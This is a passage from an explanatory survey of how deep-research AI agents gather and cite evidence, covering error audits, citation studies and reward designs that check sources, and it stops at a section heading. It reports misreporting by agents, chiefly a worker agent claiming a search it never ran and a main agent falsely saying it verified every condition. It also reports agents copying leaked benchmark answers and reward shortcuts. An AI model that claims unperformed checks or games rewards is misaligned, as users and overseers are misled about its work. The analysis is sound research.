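The tests with altered evidence detect poor research only when it leads to a wrong answer, so someone has to read the trajectory to find poor research behind a right one. Two teams published audits of this kind in 2026. One read benchmark runs by three well-known models, and the other examined a commercial search assistant.

### Errors in successful runs

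Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 questions from GAIA, xbench and BrowseComp. Each model attempted every question under two agent frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work), which produced 2,790 trajectories. The team divided each trajectory into spans, stretches of work with one aim, such as finding a candidate or checking a date.

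A span counts as an error if it introduces, relies on or finalises a judgment that is mistaken, unsupported, contradicted or premature, and if that judgment affects the path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrects do not count. In one published example, the agent had to identify a snooker match whose loser had turned professional between 2010 and 2017. It settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking that match against the clues, and later treated the condition about the loser as met because the winner had turned professional in 2016. Both spans count as errors, but three spans in which the agent looked up the referee do not, even though it was researching the wrong match.

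Two language models from different families first listed possible errors in each trajectory, with instructions to miss as few as possible. Two annotators from an experienced pool of seven then checked the lists against the trajectory, corrected them, added errors the models had missed and settled disagreements.

At least one error appeared in 36.9% of the successful runs and 97.3% of the failed ones. Errors appeared in 1,890 runs overall, which implies that about half of all runs succeeded and that roughly 500 correct answers came from runs with an error. Errors made up 6.3% of the spans in successful runs and 17.4% in failed ones.

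Gaps in the evidence were the most common fault, but runs that contained them failed less often than runs with any one of several rarer faults, such as skipping a check or fixing on one candidate too early. An outcome reward would therefore penalise evidence gaps less reliably than those other faults.

The annotators marked as errors 2.9% of the spans in which the agent searched, compared with 60.5% of those in which it chose between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote its final response. Part of this difference comes from how errors were defined, because a search counts as an error only when the agent commits to something.

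### A correct title and seven unverified talks

In one of the successful runs that contained an error, the agent had to find the title of an essay. A PhD candidate in history had written it in 2008 about a nineteenth-century conflict, and its acknowledgments thanked an academic who had studied on two continents. The essay's author gave seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019.

The main agent began with the talks, the most distinctive clue, and handed the search to a worker agent. The worker reported that a comprehensive search had identified the historian Alexis Peri, with seven matching talks. But the trajectory contains no searches by the worker, and several of the talks it listed were not clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the count anyway and said it had also confirmed Peri's education, the essay, the acknowledgments and the academic's education. Its final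 report repeated that it had independently verified every condition, and gave the correct title, *Heroes, Cowards, & Traitors: The Crimean War & its Challenge to Russian Autocracy*.

The annotators marked three errors: the worker's report, the main agent's acceptance of it, and the final report's claim of verification. The agents were wrong to say they had checked, but the annotators did not conclude that Peri was the wrong historian or that she had given a different number of talks. If the worker had named the wrong historian, the final report could have sounded just as certain.

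### Six checks on an answer's sources

Zhao and colleagues, who devised the example of four attempts that all answer "1945", looked at the narrower question of how an answer relates to its sources. A judge receives the question, the pages the agent retrieved, and the answer with its citations. It runs up to six checks and stops at the first failure.

1. The main claim has a citation to a page that exists and covers the same subject.
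2. At least two cited pages support the claim.
3. Those pages trace back to at least two evidence roots. A press release counts once, however many websites reprint it. Two reporters who each interviewed witnesses count as two roots, even if they cover the same event.
4. If the retrieved pages disagree about the claim, the answer acknowledges this.
5. If the pages agree, the answer claims neither more nor less than they support. If they disagree, it names which source takes which position.
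6. If the pages disagree, the answer gives a good reason for preferring one of them, such as its authority or date, or admits that the evidence cannot settle the question.

The score is the number of the first check the answer fails, or 7 if it passes every check that applies. The first check deliberately passes any page on the right subject, even one that does not support the claim, because the team wanted later checks to deal with exaggeration.

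Applying these rules to the four attempts gives the following results.

| Evidence behind "1945" | Outcome reward | First failed check |
|---|---|---|
| The answer cites two pages with different evidence roots | 1 | None, if the retrieved pages agree and the answer does not overstate them |
| The answer cites three pages with the same evidence root | 1 | Check 3 |
| The agent found a page that contradicts the answer but did not mention it | 1 | Check 4, if the cited pages have at least two evidence roots |
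| The answer cites a contradicting page as support | 1 | Check 2, 3 or 4, depending on its other citations |

How the miscited page affects the score depends on whether the other citations are enough without it. If only one other page supports the answer, the answer fails check 2. If two independent pages support it, it passes the first three checks but fails check 4 because it does not acknowledge the disagreement.

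A human rater who opened the citations would probably notice the miscited page. The three copies would be harder to catch because each gives the date as 1945, so the rater would have to compare their wording or trace their sources. Nobody who saw only the response could tell that a page had been omitted. Putting human ratings back into the reward would therefore restore an incentive to avoid false citations, but a much weaker one to avoid copies or report contrary evidence.

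### The audit of a search assistant

The team applied the checks to 256 trajectories from users of Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, who had agreed to let their data be used for research. All 256 answers had already passed the service's own correctness check. The source trajectories averaged about 6.5 citations each.

| Result | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed check 1: no valid citation for the main claim | 23 | 9.0% |
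| Failed check 2: only one supporting source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Failed check 3: several pages, one evidence root | 85 | 33.2% |
| Failed check 4: disagreement overlooked | 32 | 12.5% |
| Failed check 5: agreement or disagreement poorly reported | 25 | 9.8% |
| Failed check 6: sources poorly weighed | 2 | 0.8% |
| Passed every check | 85 | 33.2% |

In total, 112 answers (43.8%) failed one of the first three checks. Only four failed for having a single supporting source, so the assistant nearly always found a second page to cite, but that page often repeated the first one's evidence. A test that only counted citations would have passed all 85 answers with this problem.

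The results on disagreement come from fewer cases but are at least as worrying. For 54 of the 144 answers that reached check 4, the assistant had retrieved pages that disagreed about the main claim. It did not mention the disagreement in 32 of these, and it passed every check in only five. Since the answers were correct, the pages it left out were probably wrong in most cases. But a reader could not tell that the assistant had found them, or why it preferred the others.

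### Whether a simple fact needs two independent sources

The checks require two evidence roots for every main claim, which is too strict for many facts. If building records name Ilse Dorrance as the architect of the Brannick Theatre, an answer that cites only those records is well supported, but it would score 2. An answer that cites two independent websites and ignores a third that contradicts them would score 4. The scores show how far an answer got through the checks, which is a poor guide to the quality of its evidence.

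Sometimes no second root exists, or the agent did not retrieve one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that when all the support in the retrieved pages has one root, no truthful answer can score above 3. This is probably common with BrowseComp-style questions, whose writers look for obscure facts. They do not report how many of the 85 answers that failed check 3 had an independent source among the retrieved pages that the assistant could have cited instead. Some of these failures may therefore be due to the search results rather than to how the assistant used them.

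The check also does not depend on how an answer describes its sources. An answer fails whether it says that several newspapers reprinted a company's press release or that they confirmed the company's claim, although only the second is misleading. The 33.2% is therefore the share of answers with redundant citations, and the share that misled a reader about how much confirmation existed could be considerably smaller.

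But the strict rule does detect copied evidence, which a count of websites misses. When the team counted different websites instead of evidence roots, nearly every answer passed, because copied reports usually appear on several sites. Agents that accept a repeated false claim, as many did in the tests with planted copies, could easily pass such a count. A more sensible standard would require independent sources when a claim is disputed or the original source is weak, and accept a single primary record otherwise.

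### Whether an unsupported step matters when the answer is right

The agents had not verified the seven talks. This made no difference to readers who only wanted the essay's title, but it left readers worse off if they planned to cite the number of talks or trusted the title because it was reported as verified.

Errors also suggest that an agent may be unreliable. The percentages Wang and colleagues published imply that about 96% of runs without an error succeeded, compared with about 27% of runs with one. This does not mean that removing an error would raise a run's chance of success by that much, because errors and failures are linked by definition. An agent that gives a wrong answer has usually committed to a mistaken judgment somewhere. Still, an agent that accepts an unverified claim depends on that claim happening to be true, and the claim it accepts on the next question may be false.

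In the extreme case, the agent does not research its answer at all. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records agents that came across benchmark questions online with the answers attached and adopted those answers. An outcome reward is the same for a correct answer copied this way as for one the agent researched. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model reached 11 BrowseComp answers by unintended routes in one test, although it still got eight of them right after Anthropic removed the leaks.

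### How reliable the labels are

Wang and colleagues put a lot of work into their labels. Each of the seven annotators spent more than 300 hours, or at least 23 minutes per reading if two people read every trajectory. But the team doesn't report how often two annotators agreed before they discussed a case. This figure would have been valuable, because it is often debatable whether a judgment was premature or affected the path to the answer.

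The annotators could also see the reference answer, so they probably looked harder for the cause when a run had failed and may have been more forgiving when it had succeeded. If so, the real difference between failed and successful runs is smaller than the published one, and 36.9% is an underestimate.

Other problems push the 36.9% figure up. If a run's log is missing some searches, a well-researched claim can look unsupported. The figure comes from the full collection, before the team filtered out trajectories with missing records to select 1,000 for TELBench, a test of how well models can locate errors. The figure may also include some mistakes that the agent corrected. The guidelines exempt these, yet the team explains some of the errors in successful runs by saying that agents can recover from local mistakes.

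Language models rarely reproduce these labels. GPT-5.4, reading a whole trajectory at once, identified the first error in 14.9% of the TELBench trajectories. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using an auditing method that the team designed, had the best result at 24.1%. The team takes this as a sign that finding the first error is difficult. The low scores could also mean that the choice of the first error is partly subjective, and only a comparison between human annotators could separate the two explanations.

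The labels in the Yuanbao audit are harder to assess, because Zhao and colleagues do not state who or what assigned them. Their work on a related test set gives some idea of how difficult such labeling is. They constructed examples meant to fail particular checks, kept those for which a strong model gave the intended verdicts, and had human experts review the 1,718 that remained. The experts disagreed with the verdicts on 332, or about 19%. The test set included many difficult cases that are rare in practice, so the error rate on ordinary answers may be lower. The choice of judge also matters. Openly available models, without the special training that the team later gave its own reward models, matched the finished test set's labels between 22% and 87% of the time when they applied the checks.

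A judge must also infer evidence roots from the text of the pages, using clues such as identical quotes or mentions of the same news agency. It can miss a shared source that neither page names, or wrongly merge two reports that happen to give the same figures. The 43.8% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way from chance alone. The trajectories are mainly in Chinese and come from one service, and the team warns against applying the figure to others.

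Even with a high rate of labelling error, many correct answers would still have poor evidence. If the judge had wrongly failed a third of the 112 early failures, about 75 of the 256 answers would still have failed one of the first three checks.

### Why the audits cannot identify the cause

Neither audit compares an agent with an earlier version of itself. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all went through several kinds of training whose details their developers have not published. An unsupported claim in one of their trajectories could come from any of that training, or from the framework that divided the work among agents. In the essay question, for example, the main agent wrongly trusted another agent's report, a mistake that a solo agent trained on the same reward could not have made.

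The Yuanbao trajectories are more relevant to the question because they come from logs of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. But the audit selected attempts that had passed the answer check and did not measure how the assistant cited its sources before training began. Redundant citations might have been either more common or less common then.

Zhao and colleagues also had three models from other developers write new answers from the same retrieved pages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed one of the first three checks on 52.4% of the questions, Qwen3-8B on 70.1% and GPT-OSS-120B on 84.2%. The team did not filter these answers for correctness, so the rates are not directly comparable with the assistant's 43.8%, but they show that the fault is not unique to Yuanbao or its training.

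Some of these failures may have more to do with format than with evidence. In a related trial, the thoughts of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, included a plan to cite sources in 74 of 256 attempts, but only eight of those 74 contained a citation. A model that has never learned the citation format fails check 1 even when it has used the right page. An outcome reward doesn't cause that failure, though it wouldn't teach the model the format either.

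## Whether short-answer training carries over to long cited reports

People who use a research assistant usually want a report. On one set of science questions, OpenAI's deep research wrote answers with about 80 citations each. Most of the agents discussed so far learned from questions with a single short answer, and developers disagree about how much of what they learned carries over to long, cited reports.

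Zhang and colleagues call synthetic short questions an "effective proxy" for open-ended research, because both require an agent to keep searching for information over many steps. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) disagree in *DR Tulu*, writing that outcome training on short questions "does not extend to realistic long-form tasks", and they train on long answers directly. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) also favours rewards for whole reports, whose quality depends on planning, choosing and validating evidence, and writing, as well as finding the right answer.

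Both sides could be partly right, since an agent might carry over its skill at searching without carrying over any habit of citing well.

### Better reports, on a score without citations

The best evidence for carry-over comes from DeepResearch Bench, a set of PhD-level research tasks that each call for a report. Zhang and colleagues gave these tasks to the agents from their before-and-after comparison, none of which had trained on reports during reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored their reports on four dimensions.

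| Agent | Overall | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Instruction following | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before reinforcement learning | 33.81 | 29.57 | 24.23 | 44.05 | 41.02 |
| 4B, after training on answers alone | 34.79 | 31.29 | 26.79 | 43.81 | 41.58 |
| 30B, before reinforcement learning | 37.51 | 34.27 | 28.85 | 46.77 | 43.21 |
| 30B, after training on answers alone | 39.30 | 36.10 | 31.66 | 47.65 | 44.92 |

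Training on answers alone slightly improved both agents' reports, mostly in insight and comprehensiveness, where better searching ought to help. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports standard errors of 0.4 to 0.7 points for a different system on the benchmark's 50 English questions. If Zhang and colleagues' scores vary about as much, the 4B agent's gain of 1.0 could easily be due to chance, but the 30B agent's gain of 1.8 probably isn't.

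The choice of reward also affected the results, even with the same short questions. Adding a reward for supported conditions brought the two agents to 37.51 and 41.99. Instead giving wrong attempts partial credit for naming the right intermediate entities raised the 4B agent to 36.59 but left the 30B agent at 36.12, below its starting score.

None of the four dimensions covers citation support, so these results can't show whether the reports cited their sources well. The same 30B agent had supported fewer conditions on BrowseComp after training on answers alone, and its reports could have improved in content while their citations got worse.

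DeepResearch Bench scores citations separately from report quality, and the two can rank systems differently. In *AgenticRag-R1* (2026), a simple ReAct agent scored slightly higher than a system called EDR for report quality (42.2 against 41.0), but EDR scored more than twice as high for effective citations (12.3 against 4.7). The study's own agent, trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step question answering, beat both on quality and scored 32.3 for citation accuracy, compared with 23.8 for the next best. This is some evidence that the training can carry over to citing sources too, but comparing the same model before and after training would be more convincing than comparing it with other systems.

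### How DR Tulu trains on long answers

DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter agent from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions. It started from Qwen3-8B and was first trained to imitate about 16,000 GPT-5 trajectories, some with short answers and some with long cited ones. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions that all called for long answers.

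A long answer has no reference answer to match, so the team scored it with a rubric written for that question. Each item $r_k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative if the item describes a fault. A judge model reads the final answer $y$ and gives $J(r_k, y)$, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how far the item applies. The score is

$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, J(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric has two desirable items with weights 2 and 1, and a fault with weight −1 for padding the answer with irrelevant cited statements. An answer that fully meets the first item, half meets the second and has no padding scores $(2 + 0.5)/3 \approx 0.83$. With padding it scores $(2 + 0.5 - 1)/3 = 0.5$.

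The method's main novelty is that the rubrics change during training:

1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question. GPT-4.1 reads the results and writes an initial set of items, which stay in use throughout.
2. During training, the agent writes several answers to the question. GPT-4.1 compares them and adds items for strengths the rubric misses and for faults it has noticed.
3. GPT-4.1 mini scores every answer on every item. The program drops any added item on which all the answers score the same, and keeps a limited number of those on which they differ most.

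The last step suits GRPO because the training signal in GRPO comes only from score differences between answers in a group. The added items can also catch unforeseen faults. In a trial where the only prompt was a request to write a survey paper, some of the agent's answers contained Python code. New items penalised this, and the code became less common.

Searching made the rubrics more specific. A language model classed 56% of the initial rubric items as concrete, meaning they named something the answer should contain, compared with 22% of items a model wrote from memory.

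The team also added small rewards for correct formatting, for searching, and for citations that support the answer's claims. It switched off the citation reward after 650 of the 1,900 training steps because the reward had stopped improving and checking citations was slow. The run took 25 days on 16 GPUs, slowed mainly by limits on calls to outside services. This expense helps explain why developers hope that training on short answers will be enough.

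### Short-answer agents on the same long questions

Shao and colleagues compared DR Tulu with several open agents that they say were trained only on short questions. The most informative test is ScholarQA-CS2, a set of questions about scientific literature, because it scores citations separately. It measures both whether cited sources support the statements attached to them (citation precision) and whether every statement that needs a citation has a valid one (citation recall).

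| Agent | Coverage of rubric | Citation precision | Citation recall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B | 9.7 | no citations | no citations | 22.2 |
| WebExplorer, 8B | 78.6 | no citations | no citations | 42.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30B | 89.5 | no citations | no citations | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's tools | 42.8 | 53.7 | 40.3 | 57.2 |
| DR Tulu, imitation stage only | 81.4 | 65.3 | 51.6 | 72.3 |
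| DR Tulu, full training | 89.6 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 86.8 |

DR Tulu's 40-point lead over Tongyi DeepResearch comes entirely from Tongyi's missing citations. Each overall score in the table is the average of four numbers (the three shown and one for answer precision), and an agent that cites nothing gets 0 for two of them. The two agents are level on coverage, and Tongyi is slightly ahead on answer precision, 96.4 to 95.4.

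On the other three benchmarks in the study, DR Tulu scores about 5 points higher than Tongyi on average. That is a real advantage, especially for a smaller model, but it hardly shows that short-answer training fails to produce good reports.

Search-R1's very low coverage shows that some agents fail badly. This may be partly because such agents answer too briefly. WebThinker, a 32-billion-parameter agent, wrote about 92 tokens per answer in its ordinary mode. When a separate drafting procedure turned its research into reports of about 4,400 tokens, its coverage rose from 36.7 to 91.2 without further training.

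A score of 0 for missing citations doesn't mean that an agent's citations were false. The open agents don't cite sources by default, but Zhang and colleagues' agents learned to cite before reinforcement learning and kept citing after training on answers alone. The comparison with DR Tulu therefore can't show how well the short-answer agents would have supported their claims if they had learned to cite.

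DR Tulu's before-and-after figures are more useful. Reinforcement learning on long answers raised citation precision by 23.3 points and recall by 22.1. The trained 8-billion-parameter model did better on both than OpenAI's deep research, which scored 77.4 and 43.1 with far longer answers. Some improvement was to be expected, because the reward included a citation term much like the measure in the test. The imitation data also contained some stray tags that the citation scorer penalises. Shao and colleagues suspect that these had lowered the score before reinforcement learning began, so part of the gain may come from correcting that problem.

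The changing rubrics helped less than their prominence suggests. In a shorter trial of 650 steps, the average score across the four benchmarks was 58.2 with them and 57.3 with the initial rubrics alone. Scoring every answer with a single general rubric had a larger effect, making results worse on three of the four benchmarks.

### What carried over in DR Tulu's other tests

Shao and colleagues also varied the examples in the imitation stage. Removing the long examples substantially lowered results on all four long-answer benchmarks, while removing the short ones hardly changed three of the four. Even 5% of the full set, or about 800 examples, brought large gains on long answers. This is good evidence that an agent needs to see some long cited answers, but these tests concern which examples the agent imitates and don't involve the outcome reward.

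Skills also carried over in the other direction. Reinforcement learning on long questions alone raised the average score on three sets of short questions from 58.0 to 62.4, with the largest gain on WebWalkerQA, which requires following links through websites. This fits Zhang and colleagues' argument that searching is central to both kinds of task.

Learning to refuse short questions can also carry over to long answers. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned on short questions to refuse those it couldn't answer. On a difficult test of long factual answers, it then refused about 30% of the questions, where it would otherwise have made unsupported claims. The study didn't test citations. But if refusal carries over from short questions, the tendency to guess that exact-match training produced in *EchoSpec*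 might too.

### Four ways to count bad citations

Several 2026 studies measured citations in the answers of current systems. Their headline figures range from about 16% of citations failing to more than 90% of sentences lacking support, mostly because the studies count different things.

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied everyday use by collecting 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 prompts directly to the companies' models. They split answers that used web search into single claims and looked for support for each. The citation right after the claim supported it in 30–46% of cases. For other claims, the support came from a citation elsewhere in the answer or from a page the assistant had retrieved but not cited. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, such uncited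 pages accounted for 14–53% of all claims. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any page the team checked. Only 1–2% of the cited web addresses were invented.

These answers are mostly ordinary chat replies with a handful of links or fewer, so they provide little evidence about long reports. The team also had a model from each company judge that company's answers, which makes the differences between platforms hard to trust.

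Hirsch and colleagues examined full reports that three open systems wrote for 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Each system uses several agents that pass information to one another, and the team traced every error to the agent that introduced it. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors came from the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the final report, and most of those were missing or incomplete citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which a reader can't open. TrajectoryKit's errors were more serious, because its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attributed it to a source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit's report-quality score was still competitive with MS-Agent's.

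Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models answer research questions and paired each citation with the sentences it appeared to cover. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the facts in only 39–77% of pairs, depending on the model. The pairing rule is strict because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any the writer did not mean it to cover.

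In the same study, citations were worse when agents searched more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported pairs fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Outcome training may shorten searches, which is a worry because the agent could miss evidence, but a shorter search also leaves it fewer pages to confuse with one another.

It is easier to check that a biomedical citation exists, because most papers have an identifier in a public database. Jeong's *OpenBioRQ* (2026) had three open models research unsolved medical questions and checked 4,863 citations. Only about 0.7% of the identifiers were invented. Of the real identifiers, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim it was cited for. One answer correctly reported that a vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, but cited a study of eye disease.

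The 15.9% is a judge model's estimate, and a second judge put it at 10.6%. Both figures depend on how partial support is counted. In the main results, 37.4% of real citations fully supported their claims and another 46.7% partly supported them, although the paper elsewhere gives 28.1% for the partial group. A study that counted partial support as failure could have reported that most citations failed. In a preliminary check, people without medical expertise agreed only modestly with the judges.

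| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | Share of all claims that the citation right after them supports | 30–46% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Share of sentences needing a citation that have a supporting one | 7.1%, 28.5% and 58.7% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Share of claim and citation pairs in which the page supports the claim | 39–77% for the 11 commercial models |
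| Jeong | Share of real citations that do not support their claim | 15.9%, or 10.6% with a second judge |

Different measures can give very different figures for the same report. Suppose ten of its sentences need a citation, six have one, and five of those six citations are good. Hirsch and colleagues' measure would give 50%. Jeong's would give a failure rate of 17%, or one citation in six. If the four uncited sentences come before cited ones in the same passages, and the cited pages don't support them, Onweller and colleagues would count ten pairs and also report 50%.

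In AI-Q's reports on the 50 English tasks, citation precision was 87.6% but recall was only 64.5%, because most of the citations were sound but many sentences had no citation.

### Why these figures say little about the reward

Neither these measurements nor the audits of correct answers isolate the effect of the training reward, because none of them follows one model through its training. The open report systems also use different models and different instructions.

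Citation scores also change when training stays the same. When Hirsch and colleagues added one sentence to AI-Q's instructions telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. Replacing researchers' notes with extracts from the original pages had about the same effect. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so neither gain is certain.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) provides a clearer case. It kept one small model fixed and changed only how much of each source the model could read. The sources supported 45% of the model's cited claims when it could read 400 characters of each, and 58% when it could read 1,500. When Chaganti supplied the papers that a human author had cited on the same subject, the same increase in text raised the figure from 37% to 58%. An agent that reads short summaries of pages could therefore cite less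 accurately than one that reads the pages themselves, even if both had the same training.

### An experiment that would isolate it

A proper test would start with one model that can already write both short answers and long cited reports. DR Tulu's imitation-stage model would be a good choice. Researchers would keep one copy unchanged and train three others:

- an answer-only copy, on short questions with an outcome reward
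- a checked-citation copy, on the same short questions with a reward that also requires supporting citations
- a report copy, on long questions with rubrics and a citation reward

The copies would need the same tools, length limits and amount of training, and several training runs each, because reinforcement learning results can vary between runs. All would then write reports on the same new questions, using a fixed collection of documents and seeing the same amount of each page. The researchers would measure precision and recall together, since an agent can raise its precision by citing only its safest claims. They would also count how many claims each report makes and whether it mentions contrary evidence. People who don't know which copy wrote a report should check a sample from every copy.

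If the answer-only copy wrote fuller reports than the unchanged one but supported fewer of its claims, its search skill would have carried over but its citing would have got worse. If it supported its claims as well as the unchanged copy did, Zhang and colleagues' case for short questions would be much stronger. The answer-only and checked-citation copies are trained on the same questions, so the gap between them would show the effect of the reward. The report copy would show how much the more expensive training could improve the results.

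The test would need about 240 questions for a 5-point difference in recall between two copies to reach two standard errors, if recall varies between questions as much as it did for AI-Q. It would need somewhat fewer if both copies tend to score low on the same questions.

Scoring the citations in existing reports could provide part of the answer much sooner, since it would require no new training. Zhang and colleagues' agents wrote reports for DeepResearch Bench both before and after being trained on answers alone.

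## Rewards that also check the evidence

A developer who wants a reward to cover evidence must first decide what counts as good evidence. Three teams have each chosen a different standard and trained a model on it. Zhang and colleagues check whether the cited pages support the conditions in the question. Chen and colleagues check whether each claim in the agent's summary is supported by its own citation. Zhao and colleagues check whether the sources are independent and whether the answer deals properly with any disagreement between them.

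### Counting the facts that cited pages support

Zhang and colleagues call their reward CaRR, for citation-aware rubric rewards. It uses the same three checks as their before-and-after comparison and takes advantage of the way synthetic questions are put together, since each clue in such a question is already a separate fact. Before training, a language model splits every question into single facts and puts a placeholder wherever the agent has to find a name. For the question about the composer, his opera and the architect, with E0 as the final answer, the list might be:

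1. E1 is a composer who trained as a ship's carpenter.
2. E2 is an opera by E1 that premiered in the 1920s at the theatre E3.
3. E3 later became a cinema.
4. E0 was the architect of E3.
5. E0 designed E1's gravestone.

After each attempt, a judge model reads the agent's final response and records any name the response gives for each placeholder. A fact remains under consideration only if all its placeholders have names, though these needn't be the names the question writer intended.

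A program then gathers the text the agent saw on the pages it cited, and the judge decides whether this text fully supports each fact with the names filled in. Because the judge considers all the cited pages together, a fact can pass even if the response attached it to the wrong page.

Last, the program checks that each supported fact connects to the final answer. It starts from the answer and moves from one supported fact to another through the names they share. Fact 1 doesn't mention Ilse Dorrance, but it connects to her through fact 5 because both facts mention Oskov. Supported facts that the program can't reach this way don't count. Without this step, an agent could satisfy fact 3 by naming any theatre that became a cinema and citing its Wikipedia page.

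The evidence score $q$ is the share of facts that pass all three steps. The reward is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,c + \alpha\,c\,\frac{q}{q_{\max}}$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $q_{\max}$ is the highest evidence score in the group of attempts, and $\alpha$ is the weight on evidence, normally 0.3. Wrong answers earn nothing, however good their evidence.

Dividing by $q_{\max}$ measures each attempt against the best one in its group. If the best attempt supported only two of the five facts, a correct answer with those two facts still earns the full reward. If every attempt took the same shortcut, the correct ones all earn 1, as they would under an outcome reward. Training can discourage a shortcut only when another attempt at the same question found more evidence.

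### No credit for an answer with an unsupported claim

The reward for MedAgent-R1, the medical agent, starts from what the agent says instead of what the question asks. A small model trained to judge whether one text implies another, called an entailment model, compares each claim in the agent's evidence summary with the search results it cites and keeps the highest score, between 0 and 1. If any claim scores 0.7 or lower, or has no citation, the agent gets no credit for a correct answer. Chen and colleagues call this rule a gate. Their full reward is

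$$R = c\,g + 0.5\,s + 0.2\,v - 0.1\,\min\!\left(\frac{T}{8},\,1\right)$$

Here $g$ is 1 if every claim passes and 0 otherwise. The support term $s$ is the average claim score if every claim passes and −0.5 otherwise. The term $v$ is the share of searches that returned something relevant, and $T$ is the number of searches.

Say that an agent makes three relevant searches, and that its claims, if they all pass, average 0.9.

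| Answer | Every claim passes | A claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.61 | −0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.61 | −0.09 |

A wrong answer with good citations thus earns much more than a correct answer with one bad citation. CaRR avoids this by giving wrong answers no reward.

A strict gate also magnifies the checker's mistakes, because one wrongly rejected claim fails the whole summary. The team chose the 0.7 threshold using 200 labelled pairs of claims and passages. On these, the entailment model caught 84.2% of the unsupported claims, and 87.5% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. If half the claims were unsupported, it wrongly rejected about 12% of the supported ones. At that rate, a summary with three sound claims would fail the gate about a third of the time, assuming that the errors are independent. Each added claim is another chance to fail, so the gate gives the agent some reason to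 make fewer claims.

### A reward with no reference answer

Zhao and colleagues turned the six checks from their audit into a reward. An answer's label is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it fails none, and its reward is

$$R = \frac{\text{label} - 1}{6}$$

Running a large judge model on every attempt would be slow and costly, so the team trained small ones, called CSEG-RM. Ordinary answers rarely reach the later checks, so they provide few examples of them. To get more, the team took real questions with the pages that Tencent's Yuanbao assistant had retrieved, added documents to create copied reports or contradictions where needed, and rewrote the answers to fail at a chosen check. Training on these examples raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the labels on the team's test set from 38.3% to 83.9%.

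That judge then supplied the only reward for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model received a question and a fixed set of retrieved pages, and wrote only the answer. The reward did not use a reference answer, because the team wanted to test whether rewarding the model's handling of sources was enough to change it.

Without a reference answer, naming the wrong architect can earn the full reward if two independent pages support the name and no retrieved page contradicts it. The agent can also raise its reward by adding a source that provides no new evidence. An answer that cites only the building records for Dorrance fails check 2, because it has only one source, and earns 0.17. If the agent adds a website that copied those records, the answer fails check 3 instead, because the sources aren't independent, and earns 0.33.

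### The eight attempts rescored

The eight attempts at the architect question show how differently CaRR and a strict gate treat a shortcut. If the gravestone page used in attempts 3 and 4 also mentions Oskov's training as a carpenter, these attempts support two of the five facts (1 and 5), while attempts 1 and 2 support all five. The shortcut's relative evidence score is then 0.4, so with CaRR's weight of 0.3 it earns a reward of $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.82$.

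For the gate, assume that attempts 3 and 4 both claim that Dorrance designed the theatre and cite the gravestone page, which doesn't mention a theatre. The table leaves out MedAgent-R1's other reward terms and gives each advantage in brackets.

| Attempts | Answer only | CaRR | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: correct, with full evidence | 1 (+1) | 1 (+1.19) | 1 (+1.73) |
| 3 and 4: correct, by a shortcut | 1 (+1) | 0.82 (+0.79) | 0 (−0.58) |
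| 5 to 8: wrong | 0 (−1) | 0 (−0.99) | 0 (−0.58) |

CaRR still reinforces the shortcut, but less strongly than the full search. The four wrong answers lower the group's mean reward to 0.455, well below the shortcut's 0.82. Increasing the weight $\alpha$ would not fix this. Even at $\alpha = 1$, the shortcut would earn 0.4 against a mean of 0.35, for an advantage of about +0.12.

The effect is much stronger on an easier question. If all eight attempts are correct, four with full evidence and four by the shortcut, the rewards are 1 and 0.82. The mean is 0.91 and the standard deviation is 0.09, so the advantages are +1 and −1. An outcome reward would provide no training signal here. CaRR therefore discourages shortcuts mainly on questions the agent can already answer.

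The gate gives the shortcut the same reward as a wrong answer, but only because the gravestone page doesn't support the claim about the theatre. If attempts 3 and 4 had said only that Dorrance designed Oskov's gravestone, with the right citation, they would have passed and earned a reward of 1, because the gate doesn't check whether the agent dealt with the opera or the theatre.

### Accuracy and evidence after training

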